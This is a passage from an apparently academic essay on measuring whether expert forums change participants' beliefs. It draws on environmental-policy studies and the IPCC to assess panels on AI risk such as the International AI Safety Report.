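Forecasters can also change their forecasts for reasons other than argument. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, people who learned of a consensus usually shifted their beliefs towards it. A forecaster who sees that everyone else forecasts 3% may lower their own forecast from 10% out of deference, and researchers cannot tell this from persuasion unless they also ask for reasons. Prizes for accuracy encourage honest forecasts, but the tournament could offer them only for questions about 2024 and 2030, because no one could collect a prize for correctly forecasting extinction. In some cases, the tournament also rewarded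 participants for predicting their peers' forecasts.

### Four outcomes that look alike

Predictions of this sort can show whether people understand their opponents. Suppose a worried researcher first guesses that sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at zero because they have not thought about it. After a year on a panel, she correctly predicts that most will answer 1% or 2% and cite slow adoption. Her own estimate is still 20%. She understands the sceptics better, and may be far more pleasant in meetings, but she does not agree with them more.

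Belief reinforcement is also easy to miss, because a participant's risk estimate may stay the same while their confidence in it rises. In the Harvard survey, 31 of the 89 respondents became more confident, and Kestin and Soares found that confidence rose even among people whose risk estimates had not changed. A forum that leaves both camps surer of their original views may make later agreement harder.

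Finally, people may change only what they are willing to say publicly. A sceptic who has spent a year in discussion with the worried camp may stop calling its fears science fiction because doing so would now be rude. Conversely, someone may have changed their mind privately but feel they cannot risk admitting it. Four measurements together help to distinguish these outcomes, though the same person can show more than one outcome.

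| Outcome | Private estimate | Confidence | Predictions of rivals' answers | Public statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief change | Moves and stays moved | Rises or falls | May or may not improve | May follow, perhaps late |
| Belief reinforcement | Stays, or moves further from rivals | Rises | May or may not improve | Stay the same or harden |
| Better understanding without agreement | Stays | Changes little | Become more accurate | Describe opponents more fairly |
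| Change in public statements only | Stays | Changes little | Need not improve | Soften or move towards rivals |

### Why a comparison group matters

Outside events can be mistaken for learning, as an example with invented numbers shows. Before a forum meets, its worried members put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20% on average, and its sceptical members put it at 1%. A year later, the averages are 16% and 2%. The gap has fallen from 19 percentage points to 14, and the organisers might well announce that the two sides have learned from each other.

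Suppose, however, that researchers also questioned similar experts who did not take part, and that these too began at 20% and 1%. Over the same year, news alone moved them to 17% and 2%, a gap of 15. The effect of the forum is the narrowing inside it minus the narrowing outside:

(19 − 14) − (19 − 15) = 5 − 4 = 1 point

The forum accounts for one of the five points, and that point comes entirely from the worried members. The sceptics who attended doubled their estimate, but so did those who didn't.

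The choice of scale affects how large the effect looks. A move from 1% to 2% is only one percentage point, but it doubles the estimated risk. Another option is to treat each average as a single estimate and convert it into odds (the chance of catastrophe divided by the chance of no catastrophe). The worried group's odds started at about 25 times the sceptics' and ended at 9.3 times inside the forum and 10.0 times outside it. By this measure, the forum contributed even less of the narrowing. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the data.

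A comparison group also helps distinguish a change of belief from regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme answers to be followed by more moderate ones. Wolfe and Williams recruited only students with strong views. In their first experiment, even the students who read a text supporting their own view became slightly more moderate, moving from 2.06 to 2.48. Regression could explain this. If a forum chose its members for their extreme estimates, those estimates might become more moderate for the same reason, and so would those of an outside group chosen in the same way.

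### A study on an AI panel

Such a study would have to begin before the panel's first meeting. An outside research team would sort the candidates into camps and privately send them perhaps twenty narrow questions, such as how much releasing a model's weights adds to misuse. Each person would give a probability, say how confident they are in it, predict the other camp's average and describe the evidence that would change their mind. A few broader questions about loss of control would show whether policy core beliefs also moved.

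The best comparison group would come from drawing lots among equally qualified candidates. Governments and organisers will rarely accept that, so the next best is nominees who narrowly missed selection, matched to the members by camp, field and first estimate. Both groups would answer again on the same dates, after the panel's main discussions, when its report appeared and a year later. The team would also code members' public statements over the same period and interview those whose answers had changed.

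The questionnaire should include some questions that the panel will not discuss. If members change their answers to these as much as to the others, the discussions probably did not cause the changes. The panel could also follow the tournament's sequence, with each camp meeting separately before they all meet together, and answer a short questionnaire after each stage.

Small panels are a serious obstacle to detecting a change of belief. Suppose that the panel has 15 members from each camp, the comparison group is the same size, and individual changes vary with a standard deviation of 10 points (again an invented figure). The standard error of the forum's estimated effect is then 2 × 10/√15, or about 5 points, so the one-point effect in the example would be too small to detect. For that effect to be twice its standard error, each of the four groups would need 1,600 people. A single panel can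 reveal only large effects. Several panels using the same questionnaire could reveal smaller ones, and averaging over many narrow questions would help a little. One person can also shift the result substantially, since a member who drops from 60% to zero lowers the average of 15 people by four points.

Confidentiality is harder to guarantee on a panel than in a lecture hall. The team has to link each person's answers over time, so it needs to give members codes, and they may fear that an employer or government will obtain the list matching codes to names. Codes also do not protect the only sceptical economist on a panel whose membership is public. If a panel has two sceptics and the team publishes their average answer, each can use her own answer to work out the other's. The team could publish results only for groups of five or more, but on a small panel it might then have to leave out the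 sceptics' results.

Members who expect their answers to be exposed will give the same answers they already give in public. They need a credible promise of confidentiality before the first questionnaire, and the organisers have to agree to the study before they know whether the results will make them look good. If a panel has already met without a questionnaire, researchers can no longer collect members' private answers from before the meeting, and have to rely on old forecasts, documents and interviews.

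## Surveys, interviews and network studies from environmental policy

Researchers have tested the hypotheses on learning mostly in disputes over forests, water, energy and chemicals. Their results are mixed, partly because they counted different things as learning. Some asked people whether they had changed their minds, some asked what people had found out, and others only recorded which organisations advised each other.

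### Learning after the timber wars

Lange interviewed 20 people about forest policy in the Pacific Northwest, all of whom had lived through the fight that led to the Northwest Forest Plan of 1994. Environmental groups had gone to court to defend old forests and the northern spotted owl, and judges had halted logging across much of the region's federal land. The plan made conserving species the main aim and projected annual timber sales 82% below the average the government had allowed in the 1980s. Lange sorted her participants into three coalitions. Eight mainly wanted to preserve the forests, five wanted to produce timber, and seven wanted to leave decisions to the experts in public agencies.

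Sixteen of the 20 interviewees reported changing at least one belief. Fourteen changed a secondary belief, such as how badly wildfire threatens dry forests, and seven changed a policy core belief, such as whether active management can serve ecological ends. (The thesis gives slightly different totals in places, but the ones used here fit its figures for how many people changed both.) The framework predicts that secondary beliefs will change more often than policy core beliefs. Still, seven in 20 is a lot for a change that Sabatier and Weible think is exceedingly unlikely to happen voluntarily. But the interviews covered some 25 years and a drastic change of policy, and the framework allows for a shock to alter policy core beliefs.

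These totals combine changes in opposite directions. All five members of the timber coalition revised secondary beliefs, coming to believe that the forests and rural towns were in a worse state and that the Forest Service, the federal agency in charge, was doing a worse job. Four of the five also said that experience had confirmed their opposition to the plan. Only the preservation coalition moved towards its opponents. Half its members changed a policy core belief, and some came to accept that cutting trees could help to restore a forest. Three of the four people who reported no change belonged to the agency coalition, which put the most faith in scientific expertise.

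When Lange asked what had changed people's beliefs, 11 of the 20 mentioned conditions they had observed themselves, five mentioned experience carrying out policy, and four mentioned research. None of her categories covers arguments heard from opponents. The nearest case may be a conservationist who said he had to work with the Forest Service for years before he trusted it to restore forests properly. He admitted that he had understood the science for some time before he changed his advocacy to match it.

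He was one of three members of the preservation coalition who connected their change of mind with the end of the fight over logging. Another said he could allow himself his new opinion only "after the roar of the chainsaws had quieted". This fits the conflict hypothesis well, since people became willing to consider unwelcome evidence once they no longer felt it threatened what they cared about most.

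The timber coalition is harder to explain. Lange argued that the plan had reduced conflict to an intermediate level, which should have helped everyone to learn. When most of the timber coalition hardened instead, she suggested that conflict had persisted, and pointed to signs of the devil shift in the interviews. Both claims may be true, but she did not measure conflict separately, so she has not avoided the circular reasoning of calling conflict "intermediate" because learning occurred.

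The level of conflict may also differ from one coalition to the next, though the sample is too small to establish this. The plan removed the preservation coalition's main fear, while timber sales never reached even the reduced level the government had projected. If the level does differ, the equation for the conflict hypothesis would need a separate C for each side instead of a single C for the whole dispute.

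The plan also illustrates the risk of closed expert panels. About seventy scientists drafted its options in ninety days, working in isolation to keep politics out. Critics complained that the process excluded contrary scientific views, and members of the timber coalition were still angry about it two decades later. One said the planners "didn't take anybody's ideas". Lange suggests this exclusion may help explain why the coalition's position hardened.

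Monitoring of the plan then produced more than twenty years of data on owls, rivers and old forests, so the data hypothesis would predict a good deal of learning. Yet only four people cited research, and one member of the timber coalition believed that nobody had quantified the plan's results. Two conservationists who saw fires in places that had not burned before took them as evidence of climate change, while a member of the timber coalition asked why, in that case, the intense fires broke out only on federal land. There is little sign that both sides had accepted the monitoring data.

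### Reinforcement and change

Lange's interviews show how easily a count of changed beliefs can include people who have become surer that they were right. Surveys avoid this if they ask about change and reinforcement separately. Weible, Olofsson and Heikkila ran three waves of surveys of people involved in the dispute over fracking (extracting oil and gas by fracturing rock with high-pressure fluid) and found more reinforcement than change. This is probably the most important result for anyone judging an expert forum, because a participant who says she learned a great deal may mean that she now has better arguments for her old position.

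Fracking is a bitter dispute, so the result is consistent with the hypothesis that intense conflict prevents learning between rivals. Confirming that hypothesis would require a comparison with a milder dispute.

People's own positions also seem to matter. In *Factors Shaping Policy Learning*, Pattison (2018) measured whether people working on climate and energy policy below the national level had changed their beliefs, had them reinforced, or neither. Those with extreme beliefs were more likely than moderates to report reinforcement, while those who collaborated with people of differing views were more likely to report change. People who are already wavering may be the ones who seek out the other side, so the collaboration may not have caused the change. If so, a forum that requires committed opponents to attend would produce less change than Pattison's result suggests.

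Learning sometimes extends beyond secondary beliefs. Larsen and colleagues (2006) found that policy core beliefs also changed in Danish pharmacy policy. Lange cites a similar finding by Burnett and Davis, who followed the Pacific Northwest dispute from the 1960s to 1994 and thought that core policy beliefs had shifted, particularly among conservationists. Together with Lange's own seven cases, these findings suggest that the framework's two tiers of belief differ in degree.

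### Partnerships that aim at agreement

Reinforcement of existing beliefs appears much less dominant where people have joined a process designed for cooperation. In *Fostering Learning through Collaboration*, Leach, Weible and colleagues (2014) surveyed 121 participants in ten American partnerships on marine aquaculture, a fast-growing and controversial industry that farms fish and shellfish at sea. They found that between 56% and 87% of participants acquired knowledge and changed beliefs. People who had acquired new knowledge were also readier to change their opinions on scientific or policy questions, which Leach and colleagues see as a challenge to the idea that new information mainly reinforces existing beliefs.

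Several explanations could reconcile this with the fracking surveys. The partnerships may have caused the learning, or they may have attracted people who were willing to learn. The questions may also have differed in difficulty, since it is easier to change one's mind about a single scientific point than about an industry. Leach and colleagues studied only partnerships, so their data cannot show how much the same people would have learned in a more adversarial setting.

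Participants acquired more knowledge where they found the procedure fair and the other participants trustworthy, and where participation was diverse. This supports much of Sabatier and Weible's advice on designing a forum. But the direction of cause is uncertain, because someone who has learned a lot may remember the process as fairer than it was. With only ten partnerships, there are also few independent examples of fair or unfair ones.

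Leach and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that participants acquired more knowledge when the available science was uncertain. Participants with less technical competence also acquired more. The first result seems to contradict the data hypothesis. One possible explanation is that people who know little about an unsettled subject have more to learn. *Linking Policy-Oriented Learning to Policy Change in Collaborative Environmental Governance Processes* (Koebele 2017) offers another, that high certainty may leave participants little to deliberate about. Opponents can also accept the same data when the science is uncertain. If both agree that nobody knows how far a disease spreads from salmon farms, they already share a view of the evidence and can agree on what to measure next.

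Koebele studied the planning of Colorado's water supply. After a catastrophic drought in 2002, the state set up nine regional roundtables, which eventually involved more than 300 people, and in 2013 the governor ordered a statewide water plan. She interviewed 28 key participants while the roundtables were preparing their contributions and another 12 people after the plan appeared, and surveyed 111 participants. Certain features of the institutions and a person's innate preference for collaboration both predicted how much that person learned. An organiser who selects cooperative people may therefore see a good deal of learning whatever the forum's rules are.

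Koebele also found that people who reported learning more perceived a greater change in policy. This does not show that learning changed policy, because each person reported both, and a participant who enjoyed the process might rate everything about it highly. Her article *Integrating collaborative governance theory with the Advocacy Coalition Framework* (2018) uses interviews from a Colorado process to illustrate three propositions about learning and coalitions under collaboration. Such illustrations help refine the hypotheses but do not test them strongly.

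### Whether rivals who meet turn to each other

Learning from an opponent requires some contact, and network studies can measure contact across a whole policy field. *Can policy forums overcome echo chamber effects by enabling policy learning?* (Wagner and Ylä-Anttila, 2018) examined climate policy in Ireland using a survey that 52 of 57 relevant organisations answered in late 2013. Each organisation rated 26 policy ideas on a five-point scale and named the organisations that gave it reliable policy advice, those it regularly cooperated with, and those whose forums it attended.

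Wagner and Ylä-Anttila wanted to know whether organisations took advice from those they met at forums, or stayed in echo chambers, where people get their information from others who already agree with them. They used an exponential random graph model, which estimates how different factors affect the chance of a tie between two members of a network. In simplified form, for organisations *i* and *j*:

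log odds that *i* takes advice from *j* = a + bS + cF + other terms

S is the similarity of the two organisations' beliefs and F is the number of forums that both attend. To calculate S, Wagner and Ylä-Anttila added up the differences between the two organisations' answers on the 26 ideas and subtracted the total from the largest total for any pair. The other terms allow for factors such as regular cooperation and organisations' tendency to share advisers. b should be positive if beliefs create echo chambers, and c should be positive if meeting at forums leads organisations to consult each other.

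The estimate of b was positive, and the estimate of c was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among organisations that attended a forum, lack of opportunity does not explain this, because the eight most popular forums brought together organisations with nearly the full range of views. But fewer than half of the organisations attended any forum.

The result is only weak evidence against the forum hypothesis. Wagner and Ylä-Anttila included any public or advisory forum, however often it met, and the largest were events organised by a Dublin think tank, so few may have had the prestige and professional norms that the hypothesis requires. The survey question could also miss some learning. An environmental group might learn from a farmers' association that methane is harder to cut than it had assumed, and still not call the association a source of reliable advice. Finally, Wagner and Ylä-Anttila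 acknowledge that a single survey cannot show whether anyone's beliefs changed.

*On the Acoustics of Policy Learning* (Malkamäki, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) applied the same kind of model to the politics of tree plantations in South Africa, with a more encouraging result. Two participants were more likely to exchange information the more forums they shared, and this also held for exchange with trusted partners. The result may differ from Ireland's because of the country or the forums. It may also differ because the study measured information exchange, which commits an organisation to less than relying on someone's advice.

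In South Africa too, people tended to exchange information with those who shared their beliefs, and participants with a reputation for influence were likely to strengthen this tendency. Malkamäki and colleagues conclude that shared forums may not break up echo chambers when these are strong and many forums are polarised. In the equation above, a positive c could also come entirely from allies who met at a forum and began to talk more. To test for learning between rivals, researchers would need to add a term to the Irish model for whether shared forums matter more when beliefs differ.

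### Motivated scepticism in a professional forum

The most direct challenge to the forum hypothesis comes from a survey of participants in an international forum on ecotoxicology, the study of how chemicals harm living things in the environment. Their topics included toxicogenomics, which examines how chemicals affect genes and may improve how regulators assess risk. *Policy forums and learning in fields underpinned by regulatory science* (2022) reports that open, balanced forums governed by professional norms will not necessarily produce efficient learning in such a field. It attributes this to motivated scepticism, the habit of judging evidence more severely when its consequences are unwelcome. Participants knew that better science could make regulation less predictable.

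Suppose a chemical company has spent years learning which tests regulators accept and how they read the results. A gene-based test might be more accurate, but it might also reveal changes whose importance nobody has yet agreed on. The company's toxicologist can keep asking for another validation study, and her colleagues will regard each request as good scientific practice. The forum hypothesis assumes that professional norms discourage experts from ignoring a good argument, but the same norms can give them a respectable way to postpone accepting one. An AI company whose models pass the current safety tests would have similar reasons to be strict about a new test.

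Participants who had belonged to the forum longer learned more, while those who took part more intensively learned less. Long membership may build trust, as Sabatier and Weible expect, but people who find a forum unhelpful are also likely to leave it. The result for intensity is harder to explain. Perhaps the people with most at stake take part most actively and have the strongest motives for scepticism, but a survey of participants can hardly separate that from an effect of the meetings.

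### What each design can show

| Case | What researchers recorded | Bearing on changes of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific Northwest forests | Memories of earlier beliefs and reasons for changing them | Shows direction and remembered causes, but depends on memory |
| Fracking | Survey answers in three waves | Separates change from reinforcement, but does not isolate the effect of a forum |
| Climate and energy policy below the national level | Change, reinforcement or neither | Shows who changes, but not whether collaboration is the cause |
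| Aquaculture partnerships | New knowledge and changed beliefs | Shows that both are common in partnerships, but not that partnerships cause them |
| Colorado water planning | Interviews, and a survey on learning and perceived policy change | Shows who learns, with policy change judged by the participants |
| Irish climate policy | Beliefs, advice and shared forums at one time | Measures who takes advice from whom, not changes of belief |
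| South African plantations | Exchange of information and shared forums | Measures contact and infers learning from it |
| Ecotoxicology forum | Learning experiences that participants reported | Shows who reports learning, but not how beliefs compare before and after |

None of these studies measured beliefs before and after a forum in both its members and a comparable group of outsiders. The fracking surveys come closest to measuring beliefs before and after. The network studies compare pairs that share forums with pairs that do not, but only on advice and information exchange.

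The choice of cases is another problem. Hovis, Gerlak and colleagues (2024), in *Illuminating the collective learning continuum in the Colorado River Basin Science-Policy Forums*, point out that much of the research of the past two decades has concentrated on cases where learning occurred. Researchers who find a trusted chair in each of five successful forums still don't know whether the failed forums had trusted chairs too. The published record therefore probably makes learning look more common than it is and its causes look clearer than they are.

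### Support for each hypothesis

The conflict hypothesis has the best support, but only for its claim that too much conflict prevents learning. Conservationists in the Pacific Northwest became more open once the threat to the forests had receded, and people in the fracking dispute mostly became surer of their views. None of these studies examined rivals who were indifferent to each other, so these studies don't test the claim that too little conflict also prevents learning. The evidence would fit a straight line, with less conflict always producing more learning, about as well as it fits an upside-down U.

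Support for the forum hypothesis is weak. Irish forums brought opponents together, but organisations that shared more forums were not noticeably more likely to take each other's advice. In South Africa, shared forums were associated with more exchange of information, though perhaps only between allies. Fair procedures, trust and long membership are more consistently associated with learning than professional norms are, and the ecotoxicology survey suggests that such norms are not enough. These researchers hardly tested prestige, the other half of the definition, because they did not compare forums that experts felt obliged to attend with forums they could easily refuse.

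The evidence is slightly against the data hypothesis. Decades of monitoring did little to persuade opponents in the forest dispute, and participants in aquaculture partnerships gained more knowledge where the science was uncertain. But the hypothesis is about data that both sides accept, and neither study established beforehand which data those were.

These studies barely test the natural-systems hypothesis, because nearly all the cases concern natural resources or the environment. The Danish pharmacies are an exception. Coalitions there revised even their policy core beliefs, which is some evidence against the hypothesis, but this is only one case. The environmental disputes also had a large social component. People in the Pacific Northwest argued about sawmill closures and the conduct of a government agency as well as about owls.

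There is one suggestive history of officials becoming policy brokers. Lange cites Salka's 2004 analysis of congressional testimony, which argued that Forest Service leaders had once belonged to the agency coalition but largely became brokers after the owl crisis. This shows that officials can take up the role, but not that technical information changed their minds or that policy then changed.

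## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a precedent

In 1988, two United Nations bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a prestigious expert forum that assesses climate research for governments. Its members are governments, but scientists write its reports. People who design AI panels often look to it as a model, and it has existed for much longer than the ten years Sabatier thought learning might take. But Hulme (2022) points out in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that researchers have paid little systematic attention to how the IPCC's authors reach agreement.

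### How the panel writes a report

Under the IPCC's published procedures (IPCC, 2013), a group of experts first drafts an outline for a report, and the member governments decide whether to go ahead. Governments, observer organisations and the panel's elected officers then propose authors. The officers choose a team for each chapter, aiming for a range of scientific views, regions and experience, and a balance of men and women.

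The authors write a draft from the existing literature. Outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment on it, and then governments and experts have at least eight weeks to comment on a revised version. Each chapter's two to four review editors, who don't write any of it, check that the authors properly consider every substantial comment. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

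IPCC authors use a fixed vocabulary to express confidence, based mainly on the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement in the literature. In 2007, for example, they called it "likely" that intense tropical cyclone activity had increased in some regions since 1970, but only "more likely than not" that humans had contributed. Experts who disagree can therefore settle on a degree of confidence instead of choosing between yes and no.

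Finally, government representatives approve the summary for policymakers line by line, but accept the much longer chapters as a whole. The lead authors advise on whether the summary still matches the chapters, and may have to adjust the chapters to fit it.

The rules also require lead authors to record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus, and Hulme notes that the procedures allow formal minority reports on the summary. Participants rarely file them, perhaps because they have little to object to or because they think a public objection would be too damaging to them.

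### Where opponents met

Scientists argued with each other mainly in the chapter teams and in review, but many of these disputes were not between rival coalitions. Two glaciologists can disagree about how fast ice will melt while agreeing on how serious climate change is. If one persuades the other, the learning has probably taken place within a coalition.

Governments argued with authors and with each other, especially when findings affected their interests. Hulme lists controversies over the value of human lives, countries' contributions to greenhouse gas levels, and links between climate change and violent conflict. Some disputes were about procedure. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that at a session in late 2025, many governments wanted the next reports ready for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to examine the reports.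 They failed to agree and postponed the decision.

Organised climate sceptics did much of their campaigning outside the IPCC. Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist, in a review introduced by De Pryck and Hulme (2022) in *Influence*, mention many lobby groups that the fossil fuel industry funded to look for weaknesses in IPCC reports. Such a group could reach newspapers and legislators without the panel, so it lost little by staying away, although according to the forum hypothesis the panel's prestige should have forced the sceptics' experts to take part. The IPCC's rules also give priority to peer-reviewed research and exclude blogs, so a group that made its case mainly in the media gave IPCC authors little to assess.

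Some dissenters did take part. Richard Lindzen, an atmospheric physicist who thinks the dangers of warming are greatly exaggerated, was a lead author of one chapter in the 2001 report and remained a prominent critic. His public position does not show whether the work changed his mind on any narrower question. David Victor, a political scientist who coordinated a chapter of the fifth assessment, objected instead to the panel's process. He concluded that seeking consensus and avoiding controversy had made the panel largely irrelevant to climate policy.

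In the IPCC's first report, in 1990, co-chair John Houghton acknowledged "a minority of opinions which we have not been able to accommodate".

### The West Antarctic ice sheet

If the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated, it could raise sea level by three to six metres over a few centuries or millennia. In their third assessment, in 2001, IPCC authors gave a rough estimate of how fast this could happen, but in the fourth, in 2007, they gave none. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, used interviews and IPCC documents to find out why they gave none.

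In 2001 the panel expected the ice sheet to remain stable until 2100. New observations then showed parts of it changing much faster than the models implied. Some experts dismissed this as short-term noise, but many specialists reconsidered their views. New data about the ice caused this apparent learning, and the same specialists might have changed their minds even if the panel had never met.

The IPCC had at least four options for projecting sea level rise in its fourth assessment, according to *Climate change prediction* by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues. It could have used the existing models and added warnings, presented results from several simpler methods, or described its figures as a probable lower bound. Instead, it calculated the rise from the better understood causes and assumed that ice would keep flowing into the sea at about the recent rate. This gave a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres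 by 2100. The IPCC added that there was "no consensus" on the long-term future of the Antarctic ice. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres.

None of the people O'Reilly and her co-authors interviewed mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. The new data were the main reason for dropping the estimate, but the way the panel had organised its chapters and teams made the uncertainty more pronounced. A different working group in the same assessment faced much the same uncertainty and did give a range for the long-term contribution of the ice sheets.

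An estimate disappeared between the two climate assessments partly because the ice had begun to look less stable. A reader comparing them might conclude instead that the authors had become less worried. Anyone who compares successive editions of an AI report could make a similar mistake.

Judith Curry, a climate scientist who often criticises the IPCC, discussed the case in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012). She thought the IPCC's authors had been overconfident in 2001 and had failed in 2007 to explain what had changed, but she saw no misconduct. She would have published the full range of plausible scenarios, as O'Reilly and her co-authors also suggest. A prominent critic and sympathetic researchers therefore largely agreed on this secondary question without needing a shared panel.

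More recent work has followed authors while they were writing. *Inside the IPCC*, by O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues, draws on five years of the sixth assessment, during which the researchers attended twelve meetings of lead authors and conducted over 200 interviews. Researchers who attend the meetings can observe which argument came before a change of text, though not what the author privately believes.

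### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and her co-authors argue that scientists tend to choose the less alarming of the conclusions open to them, a habit they call "erring on the side of least drama". They attribute it to the value scientists place on restraint, which leads them to demand more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a mild one. They suspect the tendency is stronger in groups that write assessments than in individuals.

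Brysse and colleagues give an example from research on the ozone layer. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for being too mild.

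Their main evidence comes from comparing old projections with later measurements. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Results for other periods and measures are more mixed. Roger Pielke Jr. found that the first assessment had projected too much warming and that the next three, taken together, were about right. Sea level rose more than two of the three earlier reports he examined had forecast. The IPCC's statements on hurricanes were slightly more forceful than those of a later group of ten experts with widely differing views.

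Several scientists who wrote the fourth assessment replied that their treatment of the ice sheets was the best judgment possible with the information they had. Later research has not settled whether they were too cautious. *Evolving Understanding of Antarctic Ice-Sheet Physics and Ambiguity in Probabilistic Sea-Level Projections* (Kopp, DeConto and colleagues, 2017) found that including additional ways for ice to break up could substantially raise sea-level projections for high emissions. *Rethinking the "Doomsday Glacier"* (SciTechDaily, 2024) reported a Dartmouth study that challenged a severe IPCC projection and found the rapid collapse of one large Antarctic glacier this century highly unlikely.

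The case for a general bias is weaker than the case that the IPCC underestimated sea level rise. Many of the comparisons cover the same few measures over the same years, so they are not independent. An underestimate may also reflect gaps in the science rather than reluctance to alarm people. Brysse and colleagues accept that the underestimates probably had several causes.

Even a weak tendency towards professional restraint could mislead someone studying an AI panel. "Catastrophe is unlikely" is less dramatic than "catastrophe is likely", so restraint would move a joint text towards the sceptics' view. A worried member who signed the text might then wrongly appear to have learned from the sceptics.

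### What the panel changed

The IPCC established a shared baseline on the physical question of whether people are changing the climate. Oreskes's *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* describes how the IPCC had found strong evidence of human influence by 1995 and reached firmer conclusions by 2007. But more evidence accumulated over those years, and scientists might have converged without the IPCC by reading the same journals.

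Such a baseline also need not match what each author believes. *Consensus, or Not?* distinguishes a scientific consensus, which develops as a stable body of knowledge, from a "consensus of scientists", which a group deliberately expresses, often because a government asked for it. Hulme similarly distinguishes a group's collective belief from the various beliefs of its members. Some critics therefore want the IPCC to poll its experts or encourage minority reports.

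There is little sign that the panel persuaded its organised opponents. Brysse and colleagues report that accusations of alarmism became more frequent after the 2007 assessment, even though the evidence for human influence on the climate had grown. Critics did have some effect on the panel itself. After the media reported errors in that assessment, an independent review led to new rules on preparing reports, judging uncertainty and correcting mistakes, according to the IPCC's *Review of Principles* (2026). The panel learned as an organisation under outside pressure, which didn't require either side to change its view of climate change.

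Scholars disagree about how much the IPCC has influenced governments. Shardul Agrawala argued in 1998 that without the IPCC there would have been neither the United Nations climate convention nor the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on emissions. Reiner Grundmann replied that too many other factors influence climate policy to separate cause from effect, and Kari De Pryck argued that people assert such causal links more often than they show them. Governments also sometimes set a goal before the IPCC had assessed it. In 2015 they wrote the aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C into the Paris Agreement, and only then asked the IPCC for a report on it, when there was still little research on how to meet that aim.

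None of this confirms the broker hypothesis, because it doesn't show that any official changed their mind. Line-by-line approval may influence governments without persuading them, because a government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to reject it in later negotiations. De Pryck, in *Why the IPCC Can't Escape Climate Politics*, likewise thinks the panel's way of working has less to do with convincing people than outsiders expect.

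### How AI differs

Members of an AI panel would have much less time than IPCC authors to reconsider their views before the evidence changed again. An IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). The two main reviews alone normally take at least sixteen weeks, and AI companies can release new models in that time. Even in climate science, important papers on ice loss missed the deadline for the 2007 report, and an AI panel would have this problem with every edition.

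AI also raises fewer questions that are independent of human choices, which matters if the natural-systems hypothesis is right. The IPCC's experience gives that hypothesis some support, since its authors and governments clashed especially over impacts and policy, where they disagreed about how to separate facts from values. But experts can also fail to agree about a natural system when new data undermine their models, as they did over West Antarctica.

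The greatest difference may be access to evidence. Climate scientists work largely from published research, and an IPCC author who wants to cite an unpublished source must hand over a copy, which reviewers can ask to see. Few companies would accept the same rule for AI, because it would let rival experts and foreign officials read their internal test results. Pouget and colleagues warn that commercial interests could also influence what companies choose to share. A member of the AI ethics camp who distrusts the companies would have good reason to reject their figures, and the panel would lack the accepted data that learning is supposed to depend on.

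Governments are also harder to involve because AI is more closely tied to their strategic rivalry. Pouget and colleagues think officials are more likely to accept findings they helped to write, but involving them slows the work and may weaken its conclusions. They therefore recommend two reports, a broad one that governments help to write through the United Nations and a faster one on advanced AI led by independent scientists. Rival experts would have more opportunity to persuade each other while working on the faster report, since they would not have to negotiate each line of the summary with governments.

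## The International AI Safety Report, edition by edition

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing in AI to the fast, scientist-led assessment that Pouget and colleagues recommended. Governments agreed to support it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and the British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. His team published an interim report in May 2024, a first full report in January 2025, shorter updates in late 2025 and a second full report in February 2026. Experts from all three camps have contributed. The three main reports cover many of the same questions, so we can check which answers changed and ask whether the most likely cause is new evidence, new authors or persuasion.

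### Who writes it and who decides

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the written rules. The chair makes the final decision on the scope, writers and wording, and appoints senior advisers to guide the writers. A separate Expert Advisory Panel, nominated by governments and international bodies, meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts.

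The chair and his secretariat have to work towards consensus within the panel. If they fail, the chair decides, and members who still disagree can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government's official notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), presents this option as a way to promote transparency and diverse perspectives.

Only the panel has a duty to seek consensus. The writers and senior advisers have included Kapoor, Narayanan and Nelson as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists who have warned about losing control of AI. The rule for them is that a report should state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. A writer who fears loss of control and one who thinks it implausible can both follow that rule by describing their dispute accurately.

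The panel seems to have a smaller role in practice than the rules suggest. In the second full report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that the writers, led by the chair, jointly had full discretion over the content. Unlike at the IPCC, governments do not approve a summary line by line, so officials have little power to bargain over wording. Whoever chooses the writers, however, has a great deal of influence.

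Bengio is a respected chair but not a neutral one. Before the interim report, he wrote a paper with Hinton and others on managing AI risks. The interim report cited it as the view of "a subset of researchers" who expect advanced AI agents sooner than people used to. It presented its own chair's position as one side of a dispute, which is a small sign that its writers followed professional norms.

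The secretariat also depends on one country, the UK. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing it until the report has a long-term international home. Relying on one government is a weakness, since Sabatier and Weible advise forums to draw their funding from different coalitions. However, Bengio has thanked the UK government for accepting the scientists' complete independence.

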